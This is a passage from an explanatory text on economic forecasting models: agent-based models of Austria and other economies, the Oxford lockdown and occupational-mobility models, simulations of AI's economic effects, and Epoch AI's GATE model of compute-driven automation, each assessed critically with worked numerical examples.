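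Statistical estimates can be fragile too. In 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated in Nature that climate change had already committed the world to a 19 percent loss of income by mid-century, and a network of central banks put their damage function into its official scenarios. Critics then found that leaving out faulty data for a single country, Uzbekistan, cut the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper in December 2025, after banks and supervisors had begun to use its numbers.

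## An agent-based model of a whole national economy: Austria

World3 and DICE have no banks. The DSGE models that central banks used before 2008 also mostly neglected banks and credit, and they failed to predict the financial crisis and the recession that followed. In 2009 the physicist Doyne Farmer and the economist Duncan Foley argued in *Nature* that economists needed agent-based models, in which firms, households and banks differ from one another and losses can spread from one to another. Farmer and Foley thought that useful forecasts might be possible in principle, but that building such a model would be "a huge undertaking" (quoted in Poledna and Kaniovski 2026, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model*).

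At that time, ABMs of whole economies mostly described imaginary countries. They could produce booms and busts, or a few giant firms among many small ones, but no one had shown that they could forecast a real country's GDP a year ahead as well as the standard methods.

### How well the standard models forecast

DSGE models that miss a crisis may still forecast well in ordinary years. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, tested a well-known DSGE model of the United States on data from 1992 to 2007, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. For output growth, a simple autoregression was usually the most accurate method one quarter ahead and the DSGE model the most accurate two years ahead. For inflation it was the other way round. The differences for output were not statistically significant over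 the whole period, and the ranking changed within it. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to its rivals' towards the end, when the data were newer than those its designers had built it to fit.

Earlier studies had usually compared DSGE models with a large VAR. A VAR with seven series and two lags has 105 coefficients, and Gürkaynak and colleagues had only 80 quarters of data to estimate them for each forecast. Economists use statistical techniques to restrain the coefficients, but even the restrained VAR forecast worse than the DSGE model and often worse than a plain autoregression. Beating a large VAR is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts well.

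Their test stops just before the financial crisis because they thought a model without housing or finance could not be expected to forecast it. This is a fair way to test the model, but it excludes the most important event.

### One quarter in the simulated economy

*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated Austria with one agent for each person, firm and public body, including about 8.9 million people and 600,000 firms in 62 industries. Two of the four researchers, Poledna and Miess, were affiliated with IIASA, the institute whose energy scenarios Keepin had criticised in the 1980s.

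A made-up bakery that sold 10,000 loaves last quarter can show how the rules work. The quarter begins with expectations. Every firm and household forecasts the economy's output and inflation with the same kind of rule. For output it is

expected output = *α* × last quarter's output + *β*,

with output in logarithms. The agents re-estimate *α* and *β* each quarter from past data. In practice *α* is very close to 1, so the rule amounts to expecting growth of *β*, which is roughly the past average. If that is 0.5 percent, the bakery plans to sell 10,050 loaves. Other firms make similar plans, hire and order accordingly, and pay out wages that people then spend, so the expectation largely fulfils itself. The program adds random shocks to these expectations.

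Next, a bakery that expects to run short of cash applies for a loan at the central bank's interest rate plus a fixed markup. The bank lends at most 60 percent of the collateral's value, and it must keep its capital above a minimum. The central bank sets its rate with a formula based on inflation and growth. Firms then take turns, in random order, hiring from the applicants.

Production needs inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose the bakery has five workers who can each bake 2,100 loaves, ovens for 11,000 loaves and flour for 10,000. It bakes the smallest of its plan and these three limits:

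min(10,050, 10,500, 11,000, 10,000) = 10,000.

The bakery cannot replace missing flour with extra workers. Buyers, also in random order, then visit sellers, and they are more likely to choose a firm that is large or has low prices. If sellers run out of goods, buyers are left with some of their money unspent. If too few buyers come, the bakery keeps the unsold goods as stock and plans to produce less next time.

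At the end of the quarter, the program updates the agents' accounts. Every payment leaves one agent's account and enters another's. Firms pay taxes and dividends. A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt. Its workers lose their income, its suppliers lose a customer, and the bank writes off the loan and may have to lend less to others. A new firm replaces the bankrupt one. The program then calculates GDP from all the transactions and starts the next quarter.

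### Where the numbers come from

Most of the parameters come directly from official statistics. The census gives the number of people outside the labour force, and business registers give the number of firms in each industry. Input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, are used to set how much of each input firms need per unit of output, such as flour for bread. Output per worker is an industry's output divided by its workforce. Tax rates are averages that reproduce the government's actual revenue, and the unemployment benefit is the legal rate of 55 percent of net pay.

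A few of the model's numbers are rough conventions. For example, the number of foreign buyers is set at half the number of domestic firms because exports equal about half of value added.

Five series come from outside the model: exports, imports, government consumption, and euro-area growth and inflation. Each follows its own autoregression, estimated on data since 1997. This leaves a large gap in what the model explains, because Austria's exports equal about 52 percent of GDP and its imports about 48 percent.

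### The test on 2010 to 2019

Poledna and colleagues set the model to the state of the Austrian economy in each of 39 quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019. From each starting point they ran it 500 times, for up to 12 quarters, and used the average as the forecast. They also forecast the same period with a one-lag autoregression, a VAR, a DSGE model and a vector error-correction model, which is a VAR with extra terms that pull the series back when they drift from their long-run relationships. The table gives the root mean squared errors for GDP, in percent, that follow from their results.

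| Horizon | VAR | Autoregression | DSGE | ABM | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 1 year | 1.78 | 1.26 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| 2 years | 4.06 | 2.12 | 2.16 | 2.19 | 1.34 |
| 3 years | 5.83 | 2.89 | 2.78 | 2.97 | 2.06 |

Three years ahead, the ABM's error is about half the VAR's, but the difference is not statistically significant. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would arise about half the time. The 39 starting points provide little independent evidence because three-year forecasts that start one quarter apart overlap almost completely, and a decade contains only three that don't overlap.

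The VAR was also easy to beat. It had eight series and therefore 72 coefficients, estimated at first on only 53 quarters of data. A single autoregression using only past GDP did as well as the simulation of 8.9 million people, and the error-correction model did better than both at every horizon. One likely reason the autoregression matched the simulation is that the simulated firms also use an autoregression to forecast the economy, then set their output to match the forecast.

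The team claims only that their ABM is the first that can compete with standard models, and they stress that they did not set out to show that it forecasts better. The results support that claim. The ABM matched the DSGE model, which is an achievement for a method that had no forecasting record, and it also gives a breakdown by industry, which an autoregression of GDP cannot.

In another test, the team supplied the actual values of exports, imports and government consumption, and the ABM's three-year error for GDP fell from about 3.0 to 1.3 percent. Some of this improvement is just arithmetic, because all three are components of GDP. Even so, most of the model's error came from quantities that it takes as given.

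The team used revised data, which forecasters did not have at the time. Austria's input–output tables appear four to five years late, so a forecast made in 2010 could not have used the 2010 table. The autoregression and the other competing models were also given revised data, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the errors may be smaller than a real forecaster's would have been.

The team has used the model to make at least one real forecast. In April 2020 it projected that a lockdown until mid-May would shrink Austria's economy by slightly more than 6 percent that year, and the actual fall was 6.6 percent. The match is impressive but partly lucky, because the projection assumed no second lockdown and Austria imposed one in the autumn. For 2021 the team projected growth of a little over 2.5 percent, but the economy grew by about 4.6 percent. The modellers also had to enter the shock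 by hand, using data on layoffs in each industry and an outside forecast of trade.

### Later versions

The Bank of Canada built its own version, called CANVAS. In results that Poledna and Kaniovski present for 2010 to 2019, its GDP forecast errors were 17 percent lower than a VAR's one year ahead and 33 percent lower three years ahead, and both differences were statistically significant. The bank's main DSGE model did much worse than the VAR on GDP. CANVAS forecast consumption poorly in the short run, with errors about 50 percent higher than the VAR's one quarter ahead. Overall, CANVAS has the best results so far of any central bank's version, but the comparison leaves out the simple autoregression that matched the ABM in Austria.

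Meligrana and colleagues, using software from the Bank of Italy, got weaker results across the EU. An autoregression often forecast GDP and inflation more accurately than the agent-based model.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, covering 38 OECD countries and 20 starting quarters from 2013 to 2017. The Austrian team's model had GDP errors 3 to 12 percent larger than an autoregression's, depending on the horizon, but its investment errors were about 30 percent smaller. Wiese and colleagues then tested their extended model, which adds a housing market, several banks and more varied households. They fitted seven of its parameters to data from 1990 to early 2013, and its GDP errors were 38 to 63 percent smaller than the autoregression's.

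That would be a large advance if it holds up, but there are reasons for caution. Wiese and colleagues scored the models by the median error across runs, countries and dates, which gives little weight to occasional very large errors. They also chose the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most, which would favour the model if they used the test years to choose them.

Three of the seven parameters in their calibration determine how far a firm responds to its own circumstances, by planning for its own growth or by changing its price when its demand or costs change. Surprisingly, the best setting for all three was zero in all 38 countries, which means the model forecast best when its firms ignored their own situation and followed the forecast for their industry or for prices across the economy. This casts some doubt on the idea that detailed individual behaviour is what makes ABMs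 accurate.

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, forecasts economic growth with a model of about 2,000 agents that runs on a desktop computer. Its inputs are one input–output table, the size of the workforce and the normal unemployment rate. Entrepreneurs start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms that run out of money close. Once the simulated economy resembles the table, it runs freely for 12 months, and its growth is the forecast for the following year. For Austria, the average error was 0.42 percentage points over five "normal" years, about as good as professional forecasters. Jaraiz concludes that the accuracy comes from the table and that the behavioural rules matter little.

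The evidence for this is thin. Predicting 2 percent growth every year would have given an error of 0.54 points in those five years. Over all nine years, the model's error was 1.22 points, while the constant guess would have missed by only about 0.8, based on the growth figures Jaraiz lists. The five "normal" years also leave out the four in which the model did worst. For Germany, the model predicted too much growth in each of nine years, by 3.7 points on average. Jaraiz also wrongly says, in a comparison with the larger Austrian model, that the firms in that model never fail.

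Cars Hommes and Poledna (2026) applied a euro-area version of the model to the 2008 crisis. They started it at the end of 2006 and compared its path with those of an autoregression and a DSGE model. They also ran it without limits on credit, to see how much those limits contributed to the crisis, and with the path of exports supplied as an input. A run given the path of exports is a conditional projection, so it cannot show that anyone could have foreseen the crisis in 2006. The runs without that input are also a weaker test than they look, because the modellers already knew which mechanisms earlier models had lacked.

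### The free-parameter objection

The most common criticism of ABMs is that they have too many free parameters. If people always choose the best option, theory largely determines what they do, but a modeller who drops that assumption can make them imperfect in endless ways. The economist Christopher Sims called this the "wilderness of bounded rationality". So much freedom makes overfitting easy, so reproducing a familiar pattern is only weak evidence that an ABM is right.

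To test an algorithm, Meligrana and colleagues had it adjust 17 parameters of the Austrian model, such as tax rates and households' spending habits, to make GDP grow as fast as possible. It found settings at which the economy more than doubled in a single quarter. They meant this only as a check of the algorithm, but it shows how widely the model's results can vary unless data firmly constrain its parameters.

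Poledna and colleagues have a good answer for the model's parameter values. They take nearly all of them from statistics, accounting identities or legal rules, which leaves almost none to adjust. The expectations rule adds no free constants, because the agents estimate *α* and *β* from the data. The team then judged the model by its out-of-sample forecasts rather than by whether it reproduced familiar patterns.

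Their answer does not cover the rules. No statistic establishes that every household spends the same share of its income, or that a shopper's choice depends only on a firm's price and size. Changing such a rule can affect the results more than changing a constant, as the gap between the Austrian model and Wiese and colleagues' version suggests. Good forecasts would be evidence for the rules as a whole, but the Austrian model only tied with an autoregression, which is little evidence for them.

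### What AI would do to this model

Taking parameters from tables answers the free-parameter objection, but it is a weakness when the economy changes. The model takes output per worker and the inputs needed for each product from the latest table and keeps them fixed during the forecast. The tables appear four to five years late, so a forecast that starts at the end of 2026 would use one for 2021 or 2022, when hardly any firm used generative AI. Poledna and colleagues list long-run productivity growth among the things the model does not yet include.

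The simulated firms would also be slow to notice a change in growth. Suppose that growth has averaged 0.4 percent a quarter for 116 quarters, and that AI then raises it to 1 percent. With *α* at 1, a year of faster growth raises the agents' expected growth rate only from 0.40 to 0.42 percent.

To study AI, the modeller therefore has to supply its effect on productivity as an input, as the team did with the lockdown. If output per worker in the bakery doubled to 4,200 loaves, the bakery would at first still plan to sell 10,050 loaves, so it would need three workers instead of five. In this model, a jump in productivity first causes job losses, and output grows only if demand does. That order follows from the production rule, so seeing it in a simulation is not evidence about AI's effects.

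The model can then trace where the money goes. Suppose AI replaces a worker who earns €100 gross, and the firm's output and prices stay the same. The employer saves about €121, the wage plus the employer's social contributions. The table applies the team's tax, benefit, dividend and spending rates for late 2010 to that saving. It excludes sales taxes and any knock-on effects.

| Change, in euros | AI costs nothing | Firm pays the whole saving to a foreign AI supplier |
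|---|---|---|
| Worker's spending | −27.6 | −27.6 |
| Firm owner's spending | +64.3 | 0 |
| Household spending in total | +36.7 | −27.6 |
| Government budget | −64.1 | −91.9 |

Whether spending rises or falls depends on who receives the saving, as in the café economy. Here the rates come from Austrian data, and the calculation shows that the government bears much of the cost through lost taxes and higher benefits. That result is useful to a finance ministry, and the café economy could not produce it. But the rise in spending also depends on the rule that owners, like workers, spend 94 percent of their income. Wealthy people usually spend a smaller share, and all households might save more if they feared for their jobs.

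The model's record gives little confidence about the industries where AI matters most. For information and communication, its three-year errors were 65 percent larger than a VAR's, a statistically significant difference. Another problem is that all these tests stop at three years. Meligrana and colleagues had to change how firms set prices and form inflation expectations before simulated paths would settle down over about 100 quarters, roughly the time from now to 2050.

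Their software lets a user add a shock in a few lines of code, but choosing the numbers for an AI scenario is much harder. The modeller needs a path for output per worker in each of 62 industries, and possibly new values for the 3,844 coefficients that describe what these industries buy from one another. Official tables will contain those values only years after the change has happened.

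## Models of linked industries and occupations, from the pandemic to automation

The Austrian team had to enter the shock by hand when it projected the cost of the 2020 lockdown, but another group, mostly at the University of Oxford, built a model specifically for lockdowns and produced the best-known forecasting success in this field. Their paper, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2020), forecast in May 2020 that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 percent lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate that summer was a drop of 22.1 percent. The median forecast of financial firms and other institutions in May was 16.6 percent, and the Bank of England's was about 30 percent.

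The model has one household that represents all consumers and 55 industries, each with a single representative firm, so it is much coarser than the Austrian model. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, who both helped build it, still count it among the successes of data-driven agent-based modelling.

### How a lockdown spreads between industries

The model moves forward one day at a time. Each day an industry produces

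output = min(what its workers can make, what its stock of inputs allows, what customers order).

Suppose builders have orders for 100 units of work, enough workers for 90 and enough cement for 60. They build 60, and over the following days they lay off workers, who then spend less. The shortage has moved downstream, from a supplier to its customer. Shocks also move upstream. British construction buys almost half the output of the industry that makes cement, lime and plaster. If builders halve their orders, that industry loses nearly a quarter of its sales, even if all its workers can still come to work. Stocks of inputs delay the damage, so industries with small stocks run into trouble first.

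The modellers had to decide what happens when an industry runs out of an input. Many disaster models, including the Austrian one, assume that industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so losing any input stops production. But the national accounts list restaurants among the steel industry's inputs, presumably because of works canteens and business lunches, and steelworks can run without restaurants. Pichler and colleagues therefore asked 30 industry analysts to judge whether each industry could continue for two months without each of its inputs. In the forecast, running out of an input could stop production only if the analysts had rated that input critical.

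The lockdown enters the model as a loss of labour in each industry:

labour lost = (1 − share who can work from home) × (1 − share in essential jobs).

If 40 percent of an industry's workers can work from home and half of its jobs are essential, it loses 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent, of its labour. Consumers also avoid places where they might catch the virus. The modellers adapted their estimates of this effect from ones the US Congressional Budget Office made in 2006 for a flu pandemic.

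The purpose was to compare ways of ending the lockdown. The model projected that GDP would be 74 percent of its normal level after another month of lockdown, or 82 percent if all industries reopened except those that deal directly with consumers. Reopening the consumer-facing industries too would add only 2 percentage points. Reopening just a few industries could even reduce total output, because of poor coordination along supply chains.

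### Skill and luck in the forecast

The forecast came out on 21 May, more than halfway through the quarter, though before official output figures for it existed. One accurate number is also weak evidence, since several rival teams were forecasting the same quarter and one of them was likely to come close. The follow-up paper, *In and out of lockdown*, is more informative. In it, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) reran the model with every combination of six sets of labour shocks and five rules about missing inputs.

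The assumed shocks mattered most. The average loss of labour was 3 percent under a literal reading of the British rules and 28 percent under a list of essential industries from Germany, Italy and Spain. Under the literal reading, four of the five input rules gave a fall in output 8 to 12 percentage points too small.

The input rule mattered less, except at the extremes. With the original shocks, a rule that lets any input replace any other produced a fall close to the median professional forecast, while the fixed recipe produced a fall of about 50 percent. With much milder shocks, the fixed recipe missed by only 4 to 6 percentage points. Two errors in opposite directions can therefore produce a fairly accurate total, so the accurate GDP figure isn't enough to conclude that both the shocks and the input rule were right.

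The team's choice of shocks was partly lucky. In the rush, they took the shocks from estimates for the United States, which relied on Italy's list of essential industries. That list was stricter than Britain's, but it came closer to what British firms did, because many of them, including nearly all car makers, closed without being ordered to. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate British list would have made their shocks too weak, and they call their success a mixture of getting things right and getting lucky.

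Results for single industries test the model more thoroughly. The original forecast missed by about 14 percentage points on average, and a version the team selected afterwards missed by about 12. That later version put car production at 63 percent of normal, when it was slightly above 20 percent, and air transport at about 50 percent, when it was 3 percent. It did better on public administration and a group of scientific and technical services, which both had tiny direct shocks. The output of public administration hardly changed, but that of the scientific services fell to about 75 percent of normal because their business customers ordered less. The model reproduced this difference, which no one could have predicted from the direct shocks alone. This is the best evidence that including the links between industries helped.

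The links can also produce implausible results. In one experiment the team removed 80 percent of the labour in repair and installation, which makes up less than half a percent of the economy, and left every other industry alone. Total output in the model fell by about half within a month. Real firms would postpone repairs or find someone else to do them, but the model doesn't allow this once the analysts have rated repair as critical.

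### Workers who have to change occupation

Most people can return to their old jobs after a lockdown, but automation may force them to find a different kind of work. Some of the same researchers had already modelled this in *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), which represents the American labour market as a network of 464 occupations. The strength of each link is the probability that a worker who leaves one occupation moves to the other, calculated from actual job changes between 2010 and 2017.

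The modeller enters a target number of jobs for each occupation in each period. Where there are too many jobs, employers lay people off, and where there are too few, they open vacancies. Some layoffs and openings also happen at random. Each unemployed worker then sends one application. The chance that a worker from occupation *i* applies to occupation *j* is

*q* = *v*ⱼ*A*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *v*ₖ*A*ᵢₖ,

where *v*ⱼ is the number of vacancies in *j* and *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Every vacancy with at least one applicant hires one of them at random. In a large labour market, *v* vacancies that receive *s* applications fill about *v*(1 − e^(−*s*/*v*)) posts, because some vacancies receive several applications and others receive none.

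A made-up example with three occupations shows what the links do. Automation has put 100 clerks and 100 pharmacy aides out of work. There are 200 vacancies, one for each of them: 40 for clerks, 40 for aides and 120 for carers. Clerks can apply for jobs as clerks or aides, and aides can apply for jobs as aides or carers. All the links are equally strong, so applications depend on the number of vacancies. Clerks split theirs evenly, while aides send three quarters of theirs to carer jobs because there are three times as many vacancies for carers as for aides.

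| | Clerk jobs | Aide jobs | Carer jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | 40 | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Applications from clerks | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Applications from aides | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Clerks hired | 28.5 | 22.6 | 0 | 51.1 |
| Aides hired | 0 | 11.3 | 55.8 | 67.1 |

Clerks and aides lost the same number of jobs, but after one round 49 clerks and only 33 aides are still out of work. 64 carer jobs stay empty because clerks cannot apply for them. If everyone could apply for any job, 37 people from each group would still be out of work. The clerks also make it harder for the aides to find work, because they take two thirds of the aide jobs that employers fill.

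For the real network, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used automation probabilities estimated by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. Frey and Osborne had experts judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to estimate probabilities for about 700. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have a probability of 0.72, but in the simulation, long-term unemployment rises by 19 percent among dispatchers and falls by about as much among pharmacy aides. Overall unemployment rises from 5.3 percent to a peak of 6.7 percent. If workers could move freely between all occupations, it would rise only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent.

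Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, linked jobs by the skills they share instead of by workers' past moves. This network also made automation harder on workers in some sectors and easier on workers in others. The finding that a worker's risk depends on what happens in neighbouring occupations therefore holds for both ways of linking jobs.

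The figure of 6.7 percent is much less secure. Frey and Osborne's probabilities measure only exposure, and they date from 2013, long before today's AI systems. The model treats a probability of 0.72 as if 72 percent of the jobs will go, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The main scenario also assumes that the total number of jobs stays constant, because working hours fall as machines take over tasks. The rise in unemployment therefore comes only from people having to move between occupations, and the main scenario cannot show whether automation will leave too few jobs overall. The model also leaves out wages, though a shortage of carers might raise their pay and draw in people from more distant occupations.

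The team adjusted the model until it matched the relationship between unemployment and vacancies in the United States from the end of 2007 to 2018. The model fits well, including the slow fall in unemployment after the recession. But it was fitted to known data for the whole country, so the match doesn't test its forecasts for individual occupations such as dispatchers or pharmacy aides.

### Where new jobs come from

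The "Keynes meets Schumpeter" models calculate the total number of jobs instead of assuming it. They combine John Maynard Keynes's idea that employment depends on spending with Joseph Schumpeter's idea that growth comes from new products and firms that displace old ones. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) describes their common structure. Some firms invent machines or copy their rivals' machines. Others buy the machines to make consumer goods, and set their own output, investment and prices. Banks lend to the firms.

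As in the Austrian model's bakery, new machines eliminate jobs unless sales grow enough. Lower prices and higher wages raise sales, while layoffs reduce the income that people have to spend. In *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), inventions can also start new industries, whose more complex products need more stages of production and more workers. Households buy basic goods first and save for luxuries, so the new industries find customers only if enough people have money to spare.

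In this model, job creation and destruction roughly balance as long as wages rise with productivity and firms can't easily hire and fire. Dosi and colleagues compare these conditions to Western economies from the Second World War to the late 1970s. The published version (Dosi, Roventini and Virgillito, 2022) adds a more competitive labour market, like today's, in which job losses tend to outweigh new jobs. As in the Austrian calculation, the outcome depends a lot on who receives the gains.

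The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence from the British forecast. Dosi and colleagues checked that their model reproduces familiar patterns, such as long waves in GDP and the S-shaped growth of new industries, but they did not forecast any country's employment. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call such models theory-driven. Neves, Campos and Silva (2019) describe their own model of innovation and employment as a qualitative study, a label that also fits the others.

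For AI, the model's most important assumption is that complex new products need more workers, as cars and washing machines did. If AI can also do the work in the new industries, this source of new jobs gets weaker, and the simulation can't show how likely that is.

### Simulations of AI itself

A few recent models include AI explicitly. In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, Qian and Liu (2025) describe a framework of human workers and AI agents. But everyone within a group is identical, and the program calculates total output from a few formulas, so it is closer to a single equation than to an agent-based model. Its main result is that AI raises China's output by about 23 percent after twenty years. The result comes from this calculation:

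0.85^0.41 × [1 + 0.55 × (0.15/0.85)^0.35 × 1.2^0.35] ≈ 1.23.

The 0.15 is the share of China's capital that AI uses, and the 0.85 is the share that people use. Qian and Liu chose 0.15 because 15 percent of Chinese firms had adopted generative AI, although a firm that adopts a chatbot still has people using its buildings and machinery. The 0.55 comes from an experiment in which programmers finished a task about 56 percent faster with an AI assistant, and the model applies it to the whole economy. The 1.2 represents twenty years of improvement in AI. Without any improvement, the 1.2 becomes 1 and the answer is still 1.22, so nearly all of the gain appears as soon as the modeller assigns the capital to AI.

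Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, apply the same formulas to China and the United States. They conclude that the United States leads while AI mainly assists people, but that China could catch up or overtake it once AI produces goods and services on its own.

To set AI's productivity, they estimated how productive people were in 2010, calculated what people would have produced in 2019 at that rate, and credited AI with the rest of that year's GDP. Their numbers imply that AI produced about 40 percent of China's GDP and about 30 percent of America's in 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. The remainder must include better education, better management and every other kind of technical progress. The American GDP figures are also not adjusted for inflation, so part of what they attribute to AI is rising prices.

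The result that China catches up is also close to an assumption. In the scenarios where China gains most, Qian and Liu assume that its number of AI agents grows faster and faster and that its AI becomes about as productive as America's. They base the first assumption on industrial robot sales and the second on test scores. Keepin checked whether the energy models' output did more than repeat their inputs, and this model does poorly on the same check. Qian and Liu fitted curves to past data for some inputs but did not compare the model's output with later data, and they leave validation to future research.

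Wossnig (2026) builds a more careful model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, with many households that differ in wealth and in the returns they earn on it, and strict accounts like those of the Austrian model. Wossnig uses it to study which taxes a government could use if AI moves income from workers to the owners of AI. The main assumption is that these owners collect a fee worth about an eighth of all output, and that this money goes abroad if the country imports its AI. In that case, taxes on company profits, robots or AI usage largely miss the fee, and only a levy on AI sales in the country or on payments leaving it works well. If the fee rises as automation spreads, it reaches a quarter of output, or nearly half in an extreme case.

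Wossnig used data to set the spread of investment returns, and the simulated inequality of wealth is close to that of rich countries. The simulated effects of AI are untested. Wossnig varied the assumptions to see which conclusions survived, rather than testing forecasts, and reports which taxes work better under stated conditions without forecasting amounts, which suits the evidence. However, the main ranking follows largely from the assumption that the income leaves the country as a fee, since a tax on domestic profits can't reach income that never appears as domestic profit. The simulation is more informative about slower effects, such as how much of the country's capital foreigners end up owning.

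### Why a lockdown was easier to forecast than AI

Pichler and colleagues could list the direct effects of the lockdown before running the model, because governments had published which businesses must close and existing data showed which jobs people could do from home. Even so, the list was the largest source of error. No such list exists for AI, and each firm decides whether to use AI depending on cost, trust, regulation and what its competitors do. Car makers that closed without an order were an exception in the lockdown model, but with AI nearly every change is voluntary.

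The lockdown was also short. The British modellers could reasonably assume that prices, products and production methods stayed the same over three months, and they stopped their simulation at the end of June partly because their ratings of critical inputs held only for a limited time. AI matters economically because it changes prices, products and production methods. A lockdown removes workers from production, so at least the direction of its effect on output and employment was clear from the start. But if AI halves the price of legal advice, people may buy much more of it, so lawyers could lose or gain work, and a model without prices can't predict which.

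The British team learned within three months how accurate its forecast was, and could look for the reasons while the details were fresh. Someone who forecasts employment in 2040 will wait much longer, and by then it will be hard to separate AI's effects from those of ageing, trade and recessions. The lockdown model would be better suited to a sudden failure of AI services that firms depend on, because analysts would face almost the same question as in 2020, whether an industry can keep working for two months without one of its inputs.

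## GATE, an integrated assessment model of AI automation

In the simulations described so far, the modeller decides in advance how much work AI can do or how productive it makes people. GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates these instead. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change the settings. In the model, spending on chips and research makes AI systems more capable, and these systems take over tasks from people. Output then rises, and part of it pays for more chips and research. Like DICE, GATE treats the world as one economy with one representative household.

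### From investment to computing power

The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. GATE's main quantity is effective compute,

*C* = *Q* × *S*,

where *Q* is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year and *S* is software efficiency. If a better algorithm does the same job with half the operations, *S* doubles.

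Spending can raise *C* in three ways. Buying chips adds to *Q*, though 30 percent of the stock fails or becomes obsolete each year. Research on chips lets each dollar buy more operations, and research on software raises *S*. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while a better chip design helps only the chips built afterwards. The equation for software is

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *S*^(−*φ*) × (research spending)^0.14,

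and the one for chips has the same form. Epoch AI chose *θ* to match its estimates of recent progress, which are 70 percent a year for software and 27.5 percent for chips. Because of the exponent 0.14, doubling the research budget makes progress only about 10 percent faster. The term with *φ* makes improvements harder to find as software gets better. Progress also fades as efficiency nears a ceiling, by default 10,000 times the 2025 level.

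Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive, because factories take about two years to build. If the new chips equal a fraction *x* of the existing stock, each costs

[(1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1] / (8*x*)

times the normal price in the default settings. A world that adds 10 percent to its chips in a year pays about 1.3 times the normal price, and one that adds 100 percent pays 10 times.

### From computing power to automated tasks

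GATE ranks all the economy's tasks by how hard they are for AI, but doesn't specify where any particular task falls. The hardest tasks AI can do depend on the effective compute used in the largest training run. Giving a system more compute while it works also lets it do harder tasks. Under the model's default settings, this can extend a system's abilities as much as a training run about 300 times larger would.

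With this bonus included, AI can do 10 percent of tasks until the total reaches about 10^30.6 operations. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 10^36.5 operations. The 10^36.5 figure comes from a 2020 report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who based it partly on the computation done by human brains and by evolution. *GATE* calls it highly uncertain and lets users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41, a range in which the highest value is 100 million times the lowest.

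GATE uses the computing power left over after training to run "digital workers". The number working on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. The easiest task needs 10^15 operations a year per worker and the hardest needs 10^24. The model's starting stock of chips can perform about 10^28 operations a year. That is enough to run only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task, but 20 billion on a task 30 percent of the way up the ranking, more than five times the world's human labour force. So in the early years, the main obstacle is training a system that can do the task at all.

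### How the remaining tasks hold back output

Output depends on capital *K* and a combined labour input *L*:

*Y* = *A K*^0.35 *L*^0.65.

The general level of technology, *A*, stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding workers. The labour input combines all tasks with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function,

*L* = [∫₀¹ *n*ᵢ^*ρ* d*i*]^(1/*ρ*),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of people and digital workers doing task *i*. The parameter *ρ* sets how well more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE allows only negative values, which make the tasks complements, and its default is −0.65.

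Suppose that an economy has two equally important tasks, paperwork and nursing, with one worker on each, so that *L* is 1. AI then multiplies the workers doing paperwork by ten, while nursing stays as it was:

*L* = [(10^−0.65 + 1^−0.65) / 2]^(−1/0.65) = 2.13.

Multiplying them by a thousand raises *L* only to 2.86, and unlimited paperwork raises it only to 2.90. If capital stays the same, output at most doubles. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who showed that activities whose productivity hardly rises take up a growing share of costs.

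The same formula works for any share of tasks. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when digital workers are unlimited in the automated tasks and capital doesn't change. It compares the default *ρ* with −5, the strictest value in GATE's range. In the "move" columns, people whose tasks AI takes over spread out across the remaining tasks, and in the "stay" columns they can't do so.

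| Tasks automated | *ρ* = −0.65, move | *ρ* = −0.65, stay | *ρ* = −5, move | *ρ* = −5, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 2,000 | 100 | 36 | 1.8 |

If tasks are strict complements and workers cannot move between them, automating half of all tasks raises output by 9 percent, about three years of normal growth. With the default settings, the same automation triples output. In every column, the limit on output disappears once AI can do every task, so the results depend heavily on the assumption that AI eventually can.

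Growth also depends on how fast automation happens. Under the default settings, increasing the share of automated tasks from 10 to 30 percent raises output by about 51 percent. Output grows 23 percent a year if this takes two years and 4 percent a year if it takes ten.

### A planner who knows the future

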